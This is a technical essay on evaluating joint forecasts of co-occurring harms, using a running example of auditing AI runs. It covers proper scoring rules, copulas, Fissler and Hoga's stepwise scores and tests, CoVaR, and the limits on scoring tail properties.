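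### Splitting the logarithmic score

The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the logarithmic score splits into two parts. If P(x, y) is the reported probability of the cell that occurred, and P(x) and P(y) are the reported probabilities of the two separate results, then

−ln P(x, y) = [−ln P(x) − ln P(y)] + [−ln (P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y)))].

The first bracket scores the two harm rates. The second scores dependence by comparing the reported probability of the cell with the probability it would have if the harms were independent at the reported rates. Fissler and Hoga give the same split for continuous quantities. They note that earlier researchers used this score to choose between copula models with identical marginal distributions. In that case, the first bracket is the same for every model and doesn't affect the comparison.

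It is tempting to use the dependence part alone when the rates differ. This fails badly. Suppose that two harms are independent and each occurs in 10% of runs. One forecaster reports exactly that. Another reports a 30% chance of both harms, 10% for each harm alone and 50% for neither, which implies harm rates of 40% and a phi of 0.58. A third reports a 97% chance of both harms and 1% for each of the other cells. Their expected penalties are:

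| Report | Rates part | Dependence part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0.650 | 0 | 0.650 |
| Both harms in 30% of runs | 1.103 | −0.115 | 0.988 |
| Both harms in 97% of runs | 7.046 | −2.486 | 4.559 |

The two false reports score better than the truth on the dependence part, the more absurd one by a wide margin, but both score worse on the total.

Each forecaster's reported rates set the baseline for their own dependence score. Neither harm occurs in 81% of runs. The second forecaster gives this outcome a probability of 50%, which is too low, but their reported rates of 40% would imply only 36% if the harms were independent. The dependence part rewards the improvement from 36% to 50% and does not penalize the exaggerated rates that lowered the baseline. More extreme reports can lower the dependence part without limit.

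The problem also occurs with continuous quantities. Ziel and Berk (2019), in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, note that a forecast with the wrong distributions for the individual quantities can get a better copula score than the true forecast. To remedy this, they replace each outcome with its rank among all outcomes in the test period. The score then depends on the whole set of outcomes, so each outcome is no longer scored separately.

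### Harms with degrees of severity

When harms have a size, such as money lost and minutes of downtime, separate forecasts can't show how likely a run is to be bad in both ways, or to exceed some limit on combined harm. In *Foundation Model Forecasts*, Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for forecasts over several days. Infinitely many joint distributions fit the same separate forecasts and give different chances of a large total loss. Two thirds of the general-purpose forecasting models they surveyed produced only single values or a separate distribution for each time step.

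The logarithmic score can evaluate a joint forecast of severities if the forecaster gives a probability density. Forecasters often supply simulated outcomes instead, and *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) names two scores commonly used for such forecasts.

The first is the energy score. If y is the observed pair of severities, and Z and Z′ are two independent draws from the forecast, it equals

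E‖Z − y‖ − ½ E‖Z − Z′‖,

where the double bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance. The first term is the average distance from the simulated outcomes to the real one. By itself it would favor a forecaster who put every simulated outcome at one central point and hid all the uncertainty. The second term removes that incentive by giving credit for spread. The energy score is strictly proper as long as the average severities are finite. It does require a common scale, since a distance that combines dollars and minutes depends on the units.

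The second is the variogram score, which looks only at the gap between the two severities. In its most recommended form it equals

(√|y₁ − y₂| − E√|Z₁ − Z₂|)²,

added up over all pairs if there are more than two harms. When severities rise and fall together, the gaps between them tend to be small, so a forecaster who misses the dependence will expect the wrong gap. Michael Scheuerer and Thomas Hamill introduced this score in 2015. They reasoned that other scores can already check the separate forecasts, so a joint score should concentrate on dependence.

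The variogram score is proper because it is a squared error for an average that the true forecast gets right, but it is not strictly proper because many false forecasts also get that average right. Alexander, Coulon and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* that the same error in every component cancels out. Overstating both severities by the same amount therefore doesn't change a forecaster's score.

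The weakness shows up with yes-or-no harms. The gap is 1 if exactly one harm occurs and 0 otherwise, so the variogram score evaluates only the forecast probability of exactly one harm. That probability is 17.96% in the table of 10,000 runs. It is also 17.96% for two independent harms with rates of 9.975% each, and for two with rates of 90.025% each. All three forecasts therefore get the same variogram score, whatever the outcomes.

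### How well these scores detect wrong dependence

The energy score's reputation for missing errors in dependence goes back to a 2013 simulation by Pierre Pinson and Julija Tastu with two normally distributed quantities. Alexander and colleagues report that even the worst error in the simulation, mistaking a perfect correlation for zero, changed the score by only 7%.

Ziel and Berk repeated the simulation and got the same small percentages. When the true correlation was −0.8 and the forecast correlation was 0.3, the energy score rose by about 5% and the variogram score by about 25%. They correctly argue that percentages are the wrong test, because adding 100 to every penalty would shrink all the percentages without changing any ranking. They used the Diebold–Mariano test instead, which divides the average difference between two forecasters' penalties by its standard error, as in the comparison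 of the two evaluators above.

By that test, the energy score did slightly better than the variogram score. With 512 forecasts and a true correlation of 0, the test statistic was about 4 or more once the forecast correlation reached 0.4 for the energy score and 0.6 for the variogram score. When the forecast correlation was negative, both scores reached that level at −0.5. The variogram score improved when the true correlation was high. In a second simulation, the energy score detected forecasts with the wrong mean, but the variogram score did not.

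Other comparisons favor the variogram score. Alexander and colleagues fitted eight forecasting models to exchange rates, interest rates and commodity prices, used each model in turn to generate the "true" outcomes, and checked how well each score identified that model. The square-root version of the variogram score did best overall. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) compares forecasts that differ only in their dependence. Computing the energy score over small patches of the data made it more sensitive to these differences, but still less sensitive than the variogram score.

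Real weather forecasts show how much the answer depends on the score. Yi and Seo (2026), in *Learning joint predictive distributions from observations with coordinate-aware covariance bounds*, trained a model to forecast five variables jointly at 96 South Korean weather stations. They then set all the correlations to zero while leaving each variable's own forecast unchanged. The logarithmic score worsened by 2.3 to 4.6 per station, far more than the 0.0030 difference between the two evaluators, while the energy score changed by less than 1%. Most of the change in the logarithmic score probably comes from station pressure and sea-level pressure, because they are nearly the same quantity.

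Yi and Seo also forecast unusually hot and dry air, a combination that occurred about 0.5% of the time. Setting the correlations to zero changed the Brier score for this event by between −4.2% and +0.7%. For forecasts 6 to 48 hours ahead, the model did slightly better without the correlations it had learned. A forecast can therefore describe dependence well in general and still give a poor estimate of the joint rate that someone cares about. An operator worried about a particular pair of severe harms should have their joint rate scored directly.

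The two scores don't always differ so much. *Score-optimized copula coupling for multivariate ensemble post-processing* (Lakatos, 2026) describes a method that reorders the values in separately corrected weather forecasts to improve their dependence. For wind speed or temperature alone, it improved the energy score by 1% to 2% over the best rival methods, and the variogram score by 5% to 8%. When the method handled both variables together, the largest improvements in spatial dependence were 4.0% and 3.7%. Lakatos also warns that forecasts with different dependence can get similar average scores on both.

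Unlike the variogram score, the energy score is strictly proper, so it is the safer choice for the main ranking. *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models* (2026) takes this approach for simulated traffic and uses the variogram score as a supplement.

### Shuffling a forecast

An experiment can show how much a forecast's dependence contributes to its score. In *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?*, Howard and Barnes (2026) trained an AI model to forecast sea levels at eight tide gauges on the US East Coast, 2 to 12 weeks ahead. For each of 184 starting dates and each lead time, the model simulated 500 outcomes, each with a value for every gauge.

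Howard and Barnes then randomly shuffle each gauge's 500 values separately. Boston keeps the same 500 values, so its own forecast doesn't change. But a high value at Boston no longer tends to appear in the same simulated outcome as a high value at Atlantic City. Any change in the score must come from this loss of dependence.

The model beat a reference forecast made of random draws from past years at every lead time when each gauge was scored separately, but it did worse than the reference at every lead time on the variogram score. Shuffling made the variogram score much worse, so the model had captured some of the dependence, though not enough to beat the reference. The energy score barely showed this weakness. It was better than the reference's at short lead times and not significantly worse at long ones, and shuffling hardly affected it.

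Howard and Barnes conclude that the model gets the dependence wrong. The worst pair was Atlantic City and the Battery in New York, whose sea levels have a correlation of 0.98, which the model seems to have exaggerated. The evidence is not quite conclusive, because the variogram score is also affected by errors in the spread of the separate forecasts.

An auditor could shuffle a forecast of yes-or-no harms in the same way. If the second evaluator supplied 10,000 simulated runs, 202 of them with both harms, shuffling the results for Y would leave about 121 with both. The shuffled forecast would match that of the rival who believes the harms are independent.

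Under the logarithmic score, the effect of shuffling equals the dependence part, apart from sampling error, so it has the same weakness. For the forecaster who wrongly reported both harms in 30% of runs, shuffling raises the total from 0.988 to 1.103. This makes the reported dependence look valuable, although the harms are independent. Shuffling is informative about dependence only if the separate forecasts are roughly right.

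### One total for two kinds of error

A joint score ranks whole tables, so an evaluator can rank higher despite having a worse dependence figure. Suppose a third evaluator reports the correct phi of 0.083 but puts both harm rates at 13% instead of 11%. On the 10,000 runs that repeat the table, this evaluator gets a logarithmic score of 0.6935, while the evaluator who thinks the harms are independent gets a better score of 0.6930. The error of two percentage points in the rates worsens the score more than missing the dependence does. The Brier score gives the same ranking, by a larger margin.

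That ranking may suit someone who needs to predict how often each outcome will occur, but it would mislead someone who wants to know which evaluator understood the dependence. Fissler and Hoga object to scoring the copula and the separate distributions together because a difference in the total can't be traced to either. Publishing the two parts of the logarithmic score separately doesn't solve the problem, because the third evaluator's dependence part is −0.0032, better than the fully correct table's −0.0030. Stepwise scores are meant to separate the two errors by comparing the dependence only after the rates have tied.

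## How can a comparison separate errors in the rates from errors in the dependence?

Fissler and Hoga developed the stepwise method for continuous quantities in the same 2024 paper where they proved that copulas are not elicitable in general. The method combines a pair of scores with a statistical test, and a small change adapts it to yes-or-no harms. In April 2026 the economics index IDEAS still listed the paper only as a working paper, and there appears to be no published reply.

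### Percentiles and copulas

Suppose an evaluator records two severities for each run, the money lost (y₁) and the minutes of downtime (y₂). The distribution of each severity on its own is its marginal distribution. F₁(y₁) is the share of runs that lose at most y₁ dollars, and F₂(y₂) is the share with at most y₂ minutes of downtime. If F₁(40) = 0.9, a loss of $40 is at the 90th percentile.

Replacing each severity with its percentile removes the marginals. Percentiles are always spread evenly between 0 and 1, because 10% of runs fall below the 10th percentile, 20% below the 20th, and so on. The only information left is which percentiles occur together. The copula, C, is the joint distribution of the percentiles, so C(0.9, 0.9) is the probability that neither severity is above its 90th percentile. That probability is 0.81 if the severities are independent and 0.9 if the two percentiles are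 always equal.

In 1959 the mathematician Abe Sklar proved that every joint distribution F has a copula that satisfies

F(y₁, y₂) = C(F₁(y₁), F₂(y₂)).

If both severities are continuous, there is only one such copula. Conversely, any copula combined with any two marginals gives a valid joint distribution. A forecaster can therefore forecast losses, downtime and the dependence between them separately. Converting the losses from dollars to euros changes their marginal but not the copula, because every run keeps its percentile. Weather forecasters often use this separation. *COBASE* (2025) describes how they correct the forecast for each variable and station on its own, which destroys the dependence, and then restore it with a copula.

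### Why the marginals matter

Fissler and Hoga's proof that copulas are not elicitable uses the mixture test. Suppose that in routine runs, losses range evenly from $0 to $100 and downtime ranges evenly from 0 to 10 minutes, independently. Pressured runs follow the same pattern, but with $200 and 20 minutes added to every run. Both groups have the independence copula.

When we pool equal numbers of runs from the two groups, the routine runs fill the lower half of both rankings, because every routine run has a smaller loss and a shorter downtime than every pressured run. No run therefore combines a below-median loss with an above-median downtime. The correlation between the loss and downtime percentiles is 0.75 in the pool, although it is 0 within each group.

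The same shift changes every other copula except perfect positive dependence, where the two percentiles are always equal. For that case, the proof shifts one severity up and the other down. One ordinary distribution with a limited range, its shifted copies and a single mixture are enough to rule out a score for the copula alone.

The problem disappears if every forecaster uses the same correct marginals. Fissler and Hoga give two ways to score a copula in that case. An auditor can combine the copula with the marginals and score the resulting joint distribution, or convert each outcome to percentiles and score the copula as a forecast of those percentiles. With the logarithmic score, the two methods always give the same ranking.

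### A score with two components

When forecasters report different marginals, Fissler and Hoga give each of them a pair of penalties:

S_marg = S₁(F₁, y₁) + S₂(F₂, y₂)

S_cop = S(C, (F₁(y₁), F₂(y₂)))

S₁, S₂ and S can be any strictly proper scoring rules. S_marg scores the two marginals. S_cop scores the copula against the outcome's percentiles, which the auditor calculates from the forecaster's marginals.

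The pairs follow dictionary order. A forecaster with expected penalties (a, b) beats one with (a′, b′) if a < a′, or if a = a′ and b < b′. For example, (3, 5) beats (5, 3), because the copula penalty counts only when the marginal penalties are equal. A rule that required both penalties to be lower could not rank these two forecasters.

Under this order, the truth beats every other report. A forecaster with a wrong marginal has a higher expected S_marg than the truth, and so loses whatever their copula. If both marginals are right, the percentiles follow the true copula, so only the true copula has the lowest expected S_cop. Forecasters can no longer gain by exaggerating their separate forecasts to improve the dependence score, as they could when the dependence part was scored alone.

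*Backtesting Systemic Risk Forecasts using Multi-Objective Elicitability* (Fissler and Hoga, 2022) introduced stepwise scores for measures of financial risk that cannot be scored with a single number, even in pairs. Copulas and marginals can be scored jointly with a single number, so the only reason to use two steps here is to show whether a difference between forecasts comes from the marginals or the copula.

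### The two-step test

Two forecasters' average penalties almost never tie exactly, so strict dictionary order would nearly always stop at the marginals. Fissler and Hoga instead treat a difference as a tie if it is small enough to be due to chance. For every outcome, the auditor subtracts one forecaster's S_marg from the other's, does the same for S_cop, and averages each difference over all outcomes. The test then has two steps:

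1. If the average marginal difference is beyond a threshold in either direction, conclude that the marginals differ in quality, and stop.
2. Otherwise, compare the average copula difference with a second threshold. If it is beyond that threshold, conclude that the copulas differ in quality.

Each step is a Diebold–Mariano test. Running two such tests at the usual 5% level would give too many false alarms, so the thresholds c₁ and c₂ satisfy

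P(|Z₁| > c₁) + P(|Z₁| ≤ c₁ and |Z₂| > c₂) = 5%.

The normal variables Z₁ and Z₂ represent chance variation in the two average differences, including any correlation between them. Fissler and Hoga allow a 2.5% probability of false rejection for each step. If the two differences are uncorrelated, the thresholds are about 2.24 standard errors for the marginals and 2.23 for the copula.

This version tests only whether the forecasts are equally good. To show that one copula forecast is better, Fissler and Hoga test the hypothesis that the marginals are equally good and the first forecaster's copula is at least as good as the second's. They call this "one and a half-sided". A fully one-sided hypothesis would be true whenever the first forecaster had better marginals, however bad the copula. In the one-and-a-half-sided version, the last condition in the formula should be Z₂ > c₂, which lowers the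 copula threshold to about 1.95 standard errors. (The paper's printed formula repeats the two-sided condition, apparently by mistake, but its simulation results fit the correct one.)

Simpler tests would not show whether the difference between two forecasts comes from the marginals (the rates) or the copulas (the dependence). A single test of both differences could show only that the forecasts differ. The Bonferroni correction, which tests each difference separately at the 2.5% level, would compare the copulas even when the marginals clearly differ.

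### Simulated forecasts

Fissler and Hoga simulated daily returns on five assets, with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair. Both forecasters know the true model, but each day a random factor distorts its parameters. The factor ranges from 0.9 to 1.1 for a good forecast and from 0.5 to 1.5 for a poor one. The marginals and the copula have separate factors, so a forecaster can be good on one and poor on the other. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 simulations in which each step of the equality test found a difference.

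| What differs | Marginal step, 150 days | Copula step, 150 days | Marginal step, 300 days | Copula step, 300 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Copula only, good marginals | 2.2 | 58.8 | 2.3 | 88.6 |
| Copula only, poor marginals | 2.3 | 24.4 | 2.4 | 49.5 |
| Marginals only | 35.1 | 2.4 | 70.0 | 1.6 |
| Marginals and copula | 34.8 | 27.6 | 70.7 | 24.0 |

When nothing differs, false alarms total about 5%, as intended. When only one part differs, nearly all detected differences appear at the right step. But poor marginals make copula differences much harder to detect, even when both forecasters' marginals are equally poor. With 150 days of data, the detection rate falls from 58.8% to 24.4%.

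The last row shows a drawback of the fixed order. When both parts differ, doubling the data makes the test less likely to reveal the copula difference (24.0% instead of 27.6%), because more comparisons stop at the marginals. An auditor who cares mainly about dependence may therefore learn less from a longer test.

The marginal step also missed real differences in about 65% of the simulations with 150 days and 30% of those with 300 when only the marginals differed. In the one-and-a-half-sided test with 300 days, the copula step then wrongly detected a difference between the copulas in 2.9% of all simulations, or about one in ten of the comparisons that reached that step.

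These simulations are fairly favorable to the method, because the random factors average 1 and neither forecaster's parameters are consistently too high or too low. Fissler and Hoga acknowledge that real forecasters would have to estimate the parameters. They chose this design because it let them vary the two kinds of error independently.

### Stock market forecasts

Fissler and Hoga also compared seven models that forecast the joint daily returns of five stock indices: the S&P 500, DAX, CAC 40, Hang Seng and Nikkei 225. They fitted the models to six years of data and tested them on 223 trading days in 2022. They applied the equality test to the 21 pairs of models and found a difference in the marginals for nine pairs, a difference in the copula for four, and no difference for the other eight.

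Two of the models, t-DCC and t-GAS, both let the correlations between indices change over time but update them in different ways. These are their average logarithmic penalties (a logarithmic penalty can be negative for continuous outcomes):

| Model | Marginals | Copula | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| t-DCC | −13.80 | −1.33 | −15.13 |
| t-GAS | −13.85 | −1.11 | −14.96 |

Under strict dictionary order, which uses the copula only to break exact ties in the marginals, t-GAS would win because its marginal penalty is lower by 0.05. The test treats that gap as a tie and compares the copulas, where t-DCC is better by a statistically significant 0.22. An ordinary test of the totals also finds a significant difference, but it can't show that the difference comes from the copula.

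### What a tie leaves open

Two models can differ even when a test detects no difference between them. In the stock market comparison, the test detected no difference between t-CCC and GO-GARCH, or between GO-GARCH and N-DCC, but it did detect one between the marginals of t-CCC and N-DCC. The three models can't all be equally good, so the test must have missed a difference in at least one of the first two pairs.

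To get stronger evidence of a tie, an auditor could decide beforehand how large a difference is negligible, then check that the whole confidence interval for the marginal difference is within that limit. With several forecasters or scores, the intervals have to allow for the number of comparisons. New Economics Papers' forecasting bulletin, *nep-for* (2026), describes a method for calculating confidence bands that hold for many expected scores at once.

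Two forecasters can truly tie on S_marg and still disagree about the marginals. S_marg is a sum, so one forecaster may be better on losses and the other on downtime. Different strengths can also cancel out within a single marginal. In *Statistical Inference for Score Decomposition*, Dimitriadis and Puke (2026) split scores into parts, including one that measures discrimination, the ability to tell cases with high outcomes from cases with low ones. In surveys of expected inflation, they found that discrimination can differ significantly even when overall accuracy does not.

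The most serious problem arises when both forecasters are wrong in the same way. In the routine runs, losses of $0 to $100 and downtime of 0 to 10 minutes are independent. Suppose two forecasters both expect losses to range evenly up to $200 and downtime up to 20 minutes, so they tie exactly on the marginals. One correctly reports independence, while the other reports the copula from the pooled runs, in which the two severities are always both below or both above their medians.

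Every actual outcome is in the lower half of both forecast ranges. The false copula gives that region twice the probability density that independence does, so its logarithmic penalty is lower by ln 2, or about 0.69, on every run. The forecaster who is wrong about the dependence therefore gets the better score, and more data only makes the result look more certain.

To guard against this, Fissler and Hoga recommend checking that each forecaster's percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 1. In this example the percentiles would all be below 0.5, so the error would be obvious.

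A good ranking also doesn't show that a copula is accurate, since the best of several forecasts may still be poor. Fissler and Hoga suggest a separate check from Johanna Ziegel and Tilmann Gneiting's *Copula Calibration* (2013), which turns each joint outcome into a single number. If the forecast is right, these numbers should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. But according to *Calibrated Multivariate Regression with Localized PIT Mappings* (2024), this check isolates errors in the copula only if all the marginals are calibrated.

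### Adapting the method to yes-or-no harms

Sklar's theorem is much less useful for yes-or-no harms. In the earlier table of 10,000 runs, false claims of success (X) and unauthorised writes (Y) each have a rate of 11%. If 0 means no harm and 1 means harm, F₁ and F₂ take only the values 0.89 and 1 on the observed outcomes, so the "percentiles" don't spread evenly. The table fixes the copula at only one informative point:

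C(0.89, 0.89) = 0.8002,

which is the probability that neither harm occurs. Infinitely many copulas pass through this point, and no number of runs could show which is right.

Geenens (2019), in *An essay on copula modelling for discrete random vectors*, shows that even if the two harms are independent, many of the copulas that fit the table describe dependence. *A subcopula characterization of dependence for the Multivariate Bernoulli Distribution* (2024) concludes that dependence measures based on copulas therefore have no unique value for such data. Some statisticians add random noise to make the outcomes continuous, which produces a single copula, but *Towards a universal representation of statistical dependence* (2023) finds that this copula still depends on the marginals. Geenens recommends abandoning the full copula and describing the dependence with a single number, such as the odds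 ratio.

The stepwise score can use the joint rate as that number. No published source appears to set out this version, but it follows from the same reasoning. For reported harm rates p and q and a reported joint rate j, the two penalties are

S_rates = (p − X)² + (q − Y)²

S_joint = (j − XY)²

in dictionary order. The expected S_rates is lowest only at the true harm rates, and the expected S_joint only at the true joint rate. A forecaster can still report phi or the odds ratio, which the auditor converts to a joint rate as before.

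Three evaluators from the earlier examples show how this works on 10,000 new runs that repeat the table:

| Evaluator | Harm rates | Phi | Joint rate | S_rates | S_joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11% | 0 | 1.21% | 0.1958 | 0.01986 |
| Second | 11% | 0.083 | 2.02% | 0.1958 | 0.01979 |
| Third | 13% | 0.083 | 2.63% | 0.1966 | 0.01983 |

The first two evaluators report the same rates, so only the joint rate matters and the ordinary threshold of 1.96 standard errors applies. If the runs are independent, the second evaluator scores better by 2.9 standard errors. The Brier score for the whole table separated them by only 2.1 standard errors, because it also includes chance variation in the other cells.

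The third evaluator scores worse than each of the others on S_rates, by 4.3 standard errors. An auditor can tell from this that the error is in the harm rates, which a single joint score could not show. But the test ends at this step, so the evaluator gets no credit for its correct phi.

With only 1,000 runs, the gap in S_rates would average 1.4 standard errors, so the auditor would usually miss it and go on to compare the joint rates. Detecting this error of two percentage points with 80% probability takes about 5,000 independent runs. If several runs share a task, the auditor should group the runs by task when calculating standard errors, and would probably need more runs. Fissler and Hoga's proof allows this grouping because it requires only that the average differences be approximately normal and that the auditor can estimate their covariance.

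Wrong rates can still distort the comparison of dependence. Suppose a fourth evaluator also reports harm rates of 13% but thinks the harms are independent, which implies a joint rate of 1.69%. This evaluator ties with the third on the rates but scores better on S_joint, despite having the worse phi, because 1.69% is closer to the true 2.02% than 2.63% is. Comparing the reported 13% with the new runs would reveal the problem, since the observed rate of 11% has a standard error of only about 0.3 percentage points.

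To compare dependence when harm rates differ, an auditor could replace every evaluator's rates with those observed in the new runs. The result for known marginals then applies only approximately, because the observed rates have some sampling error. With rates of 11%, the third evaluator's phi of 0.083 gives a joint rate of 2.02%, which ties with the second evaluator and beats the first. The odds ratio is safer than phi because it is compatible with any harm rates strictly between 0% and 100%. The third evaluator's table has an odds ratio of 1.87, which gives a joint rate of 1.93%, still much better than the first evaluator's 1.21%. The substitution works only when one dependence figure covers many runs, so it can't be used when the forecast changes with every run.

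## What changes for rare and extreme harms?

Rare harms are hard to score because they may not occur at all during a test. A joint rate of 1 in 100,000 runs is elicitable like any other, but two harms with that joint rate have a 90% chance of never coinciding in 10,000 runs. If they never coincide, a forecaster who reported zero would score better than one who reported the true rate. An auditor would need about 300,000 independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing the combination at least once.

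Extreme harms add a different problem. Some summaries of how bad two harms can be together have no usable score, even with unlimited runs.

### Value-at-Risk and CoVaR

Let L be the money lost in a run and D the minutes of downtime. The Value-at-Risk (VaR) of L at the 95% level is the loss that only 5% of runs exceed. If this VaR is $400, then 500 of 10,000 runs lose more than $400. Financial analysts would say L is "in distress" in those runs. CoVaR is the 95% VaR of D among the distressed runs. If CoVaR is 90 minutes, then 25 of the 500 runs have more than 90 minutes of downtime.

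Economists introduced CoVaR to study how trouble at one bank, or in a whole market, endangers other institutions. For an AI system, an operator could use it to estimate how long the downtime could last in a run that has already cost a lot of money. CoVaR also rises when downtime gets longer in general, so it does not measure dependence alone. If L and D were independent, it would equal the ordinary VaR of D.

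CoVaR fails the mixture test and so cannot be scored alone. In their 2022 paper on systemic risk, Fissler and Hoga use two groups in which the severities are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8. The groups differ only in L, which is two standard deviations higher in one than in the other. CoVaR is 2.77 standard deviations above the mean of D in each group, but about 2.58 in an even mixture. (The paper gives 3.20 for the mixture, apparently because it counts both groups equally, although nearly all the distressed cases come from one of them. Either value fails the test.)

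### Why reporting both numbers is not enough

Phi became scorable when the forecaster also reported the two harm rates. The natural counterpart is to report CoVaR, c, together with the VaR that defines distress, v. An auditor can check whether such a pair is right, because under mild conditions only the true values satisfy both of these requirements:

1. 95% of runs have a loss of at most v.
2. Of the runs with a larger loss, 95% have a downtime of at most c.

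Calibration requires both that 5% of runs exceed v and that 5% of those runs exceed c. Earlier researchers proposed checking only that 0.25% of runs (5% of 5%) exceed both thresholds, but opposite errors can cancel out. If 10% of runs exceed v and 2.5% of those exceed c, 0.25% still exceed both.

In symbols, the average of each of these functions must be zero:

V₁ = 1{L ≤ v} − 0.95

V₂ = 1{L > v} (1{D ≤ c} − 0.95)

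The notation 1{…} means 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. For a single number, integrating an identification function like these gives a score. For two numbers, the auditor needs one score whose expected value has the right slope both as v changes and as c changes. The two slopes have to be consistent with each other, as they are on a landscape, where walking east and then north gains the same height as walking north and then east.

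Fissler and Hoga prove that no smooth score for VaR and CoVaR can meet this requirement. They first show that the slope in v must be a multiple of the average of V₁, say h times it, and the slope in c a multiple of the average of V₂, say k times it. Both h and k may depend on v and c. If L and D are independent, with distribution functions F and G, the slopes fit together only if

(∂h/∂c)(F(v) − 0.95) = (G(c) − 0.95) [(∂k/∂v)(1 − F(v)) − k f(v)].

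Here f(v) is the density of losses at v, which reflects how many runs have a loss very close to v. Two distributions can have different densities at v but agree on everything else in the equation, and the equation can then hold for both only if k is zero. In that case the slope in c is zero everywhere, so the expected penalty does not depend on the reported CoVaR.

The proof assumes that the expected penalty is twice continuously differentiable in the two reports, so it does not rule out very irregular scores. Phi avoids the problem because phi and the harm rates are another way of writing three averages, each of which can be scored with its own squared error. With CoVaR, the reported v determines which runs count when the auditor scores c.

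### A stepwise score and a test on stock markets

The remedy is again a pair of penalties in dictionary order:

S_VaR = (1{L ≤ v} − 0.95)(v − L)

S_CoVaR = 1{L > v} (1{D ≤ c} − 0.95)(c − D)

The first penalty is 0.95 times the amount by which the loss exceeds v, or 0.05 times the amount by which it falls short, so its expected value is lowest when v is the true VaR. The second penalty compares downtime with c using the same weights, but only in runs where the loss exceeds v. When v is correct, these are the runs that define CoVaR, so the best report for c is the true CoVaR.

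Fissler and Hoga applied a stepwise score of this kind to daily losses on the American S&P 500 and German DAX 30 stock indices from 2000 to 2020. They replaced the two penalties above with variants from the same family, for which multiplying all losses and forecasts by a constant does not change the score differences. They forecast the VaR of the S&P 500 and the CoVaR of the DAX on days when the S&P 500 was in distress. A simple benchmark model joined the two indices with a Gaussian copula, which is the dependence structure of a normal distribution. The rival model used a t-copula, which makes joint extremes more common, and let falls in an index affect its volatility differently from rises.

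Over 4,193 days of forecasts, the S&P 500 should have exceeded its VaR on about 210 days. It exceeded it on 213 days under the benchmark and 218 under the rival. On those days, the DAX exceeded its CoVaR 15 times under the benchmark and 16 times under the rival. Both rates are about 7% instead of the intended 5%, a gap that chance could explain. The rival had lower average penalties for both VaR and CoVaR. The difference in VaR was small enough to count as a tie, and the stepwise test favored the rival with a p-value of 2.9%.

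This is not clear evidence for the t-copula, because the rival also modeled the individual indices differently. The first step checks only the VaR of the S&P 500, so better forecasts of the DAX's own volatility could have improved its CoVaR forecasts without a better model of the dependence. When VaR forecasts clearly differ in quality, Fissler and Hoga recommend giving both forecasters the better VaR model and comparing CoVaR again, so that both are judged on the same distressed days.

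The test also needs a lot of data. More than 4,000 days included only a little over 200 distressed days, and a single year, the usual period for bank regulators, would include about a dozen. Likewise, at the 99% level for both severities, 10,000 AI runs contain 100 distressed runs, and only one of those should exceed CoVaR. A lower threshold for distress, such as 90%, gives the auditor more distressed runs to test, but they are less extreme.

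### Properties that no score can assess

VaR and CoVaR describe events that occur in a large enough sample. Extreme value theory also uses summaries of what happens beyond any threshold, however high. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) proves that average penalties cannot reliably rank forecasts of these summaries.

The simplest example is the largest possible loss. Suppose routine runs can lose up to $100 and pressured runs up to $10,000. Any mixture of the two can lose up to $10,000, even if only one run in a million is pressured. Brehmer and Strokorb call a summary a max-functional if its value for a mixture is always the larger of its values for the two parts.

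Such summaries pass the mixture test, because two groups with the same largest possible loss still have it when mixed, but a different argument rules them out. Suppose a strictly consistent score existed. A report of $100 would then have a lower expected penalty than a report of $10,000 on routine runs alone, and a higher one on pressured runs alone. Since expected penalties mix in proportion, the two reports must tie at some mix of routine and pressured runs. But the true value for that mix is still $10,000, so the report of $10,000 should have a strictly lower expected penalty there.

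The coefficient of tail dependence, η, is a max-functional that measures dependence directly. It describes how quickly joint extremes become rarer as the threshold rises. Suppose L and D both have power-law tails, measured on a common scale, and each exceeds a high threshold in 1 run in 1,000. If η is 0.5, as under independence, both exceed it in roughly 1 run in 1,000,000. If η is 0.75, both exceed it in roughly 1 in 10,000, and if η is 1, in roughly some fixed fraction of 1 in 1,000. When two groups of runs with the same individual tails are mixed, the mixture has the larger of their η values, however small the group with that value is.

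Brehmer and Strokorb show that reporting any finite set of well-behaved additional values with a max-functional does not make it scorable, either jointly or stepwise. "Well-behaved" mainly means that each value is elicitable and changes continuously as groups are mixed. The proof for η, which can reach its maximum of 1, requires a slightly stronger condition on those values.

Even when a forecast gives the whole distribution, its score may barely penalize a large error in the largest possible loss. Suppose true losses never exceed $10,000, and a forecast mixes their true distribution with a one-in-a-million chance of a loss of up to $1 billion. The forecast's largest possible loss is 100,000 times too high, but its expected logarithmic penalty rises by no more than about 0.000001, because it assigns almost the correct probability to every loss that can actually occur. Making the added chance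 smaller brings the penalty arbitrarily close to its minimum, while the forecast's largest possible loss remains $1 billion. Brehmer and Strokorb prove that this construction works for every proper scoring rule with finite expected penalties, and for every max-functional as long as some distribution has a higher value than the true one.

The result is narrower than the paper's title. A strictly proper score still gives the true distribution the lowest expected penalty, but the margin can be too small to detect with any feasible number of runs. Scoring still works for high quantiles and for the probability that a run crosses fixed limits, such as a loss above $10,000 together with more than five hours of downtime. Brehmer and Strokorb note that tail parameters are often used only to estimate such quantities.

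The theorems also assume that the distributions under consideration include all their mixtures. This assumption fails if an auditor knows that every loss L above a known minimum m follows an exact power law. The speed at which the tail declines is then 1 divided by the mean of ln(L/m), and that mean is elicitable. But the score then uses ordinary losses to judge extreme ones, so its reliability depends on how well the power law describes both.

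### Four levels of scorability

These findings and the earlier results sort claims about co-occurring harms into four levels. No published source appears to arrange them this way.

| Level | Examples | What the auditor scores |
|---|---|---|
| Scorable alone | Joint rate; rate of Y given X; VaR of one severity; probability that both severities cross fixed limits | The figure itself |
| Scorable jointly with the rates | Phi; odds ratio; Yule's Q; a copula with its marginals | The figure and the rates or marginals, in a single score |
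| Scorable only stepwise | CoVaR with VaR | VaR first, then CoVaR if VaR is tied |
| Not scorable from observed outcomes | Largest possible loss; speed of tail decline; η | Nothing that reliably separates true from false values |

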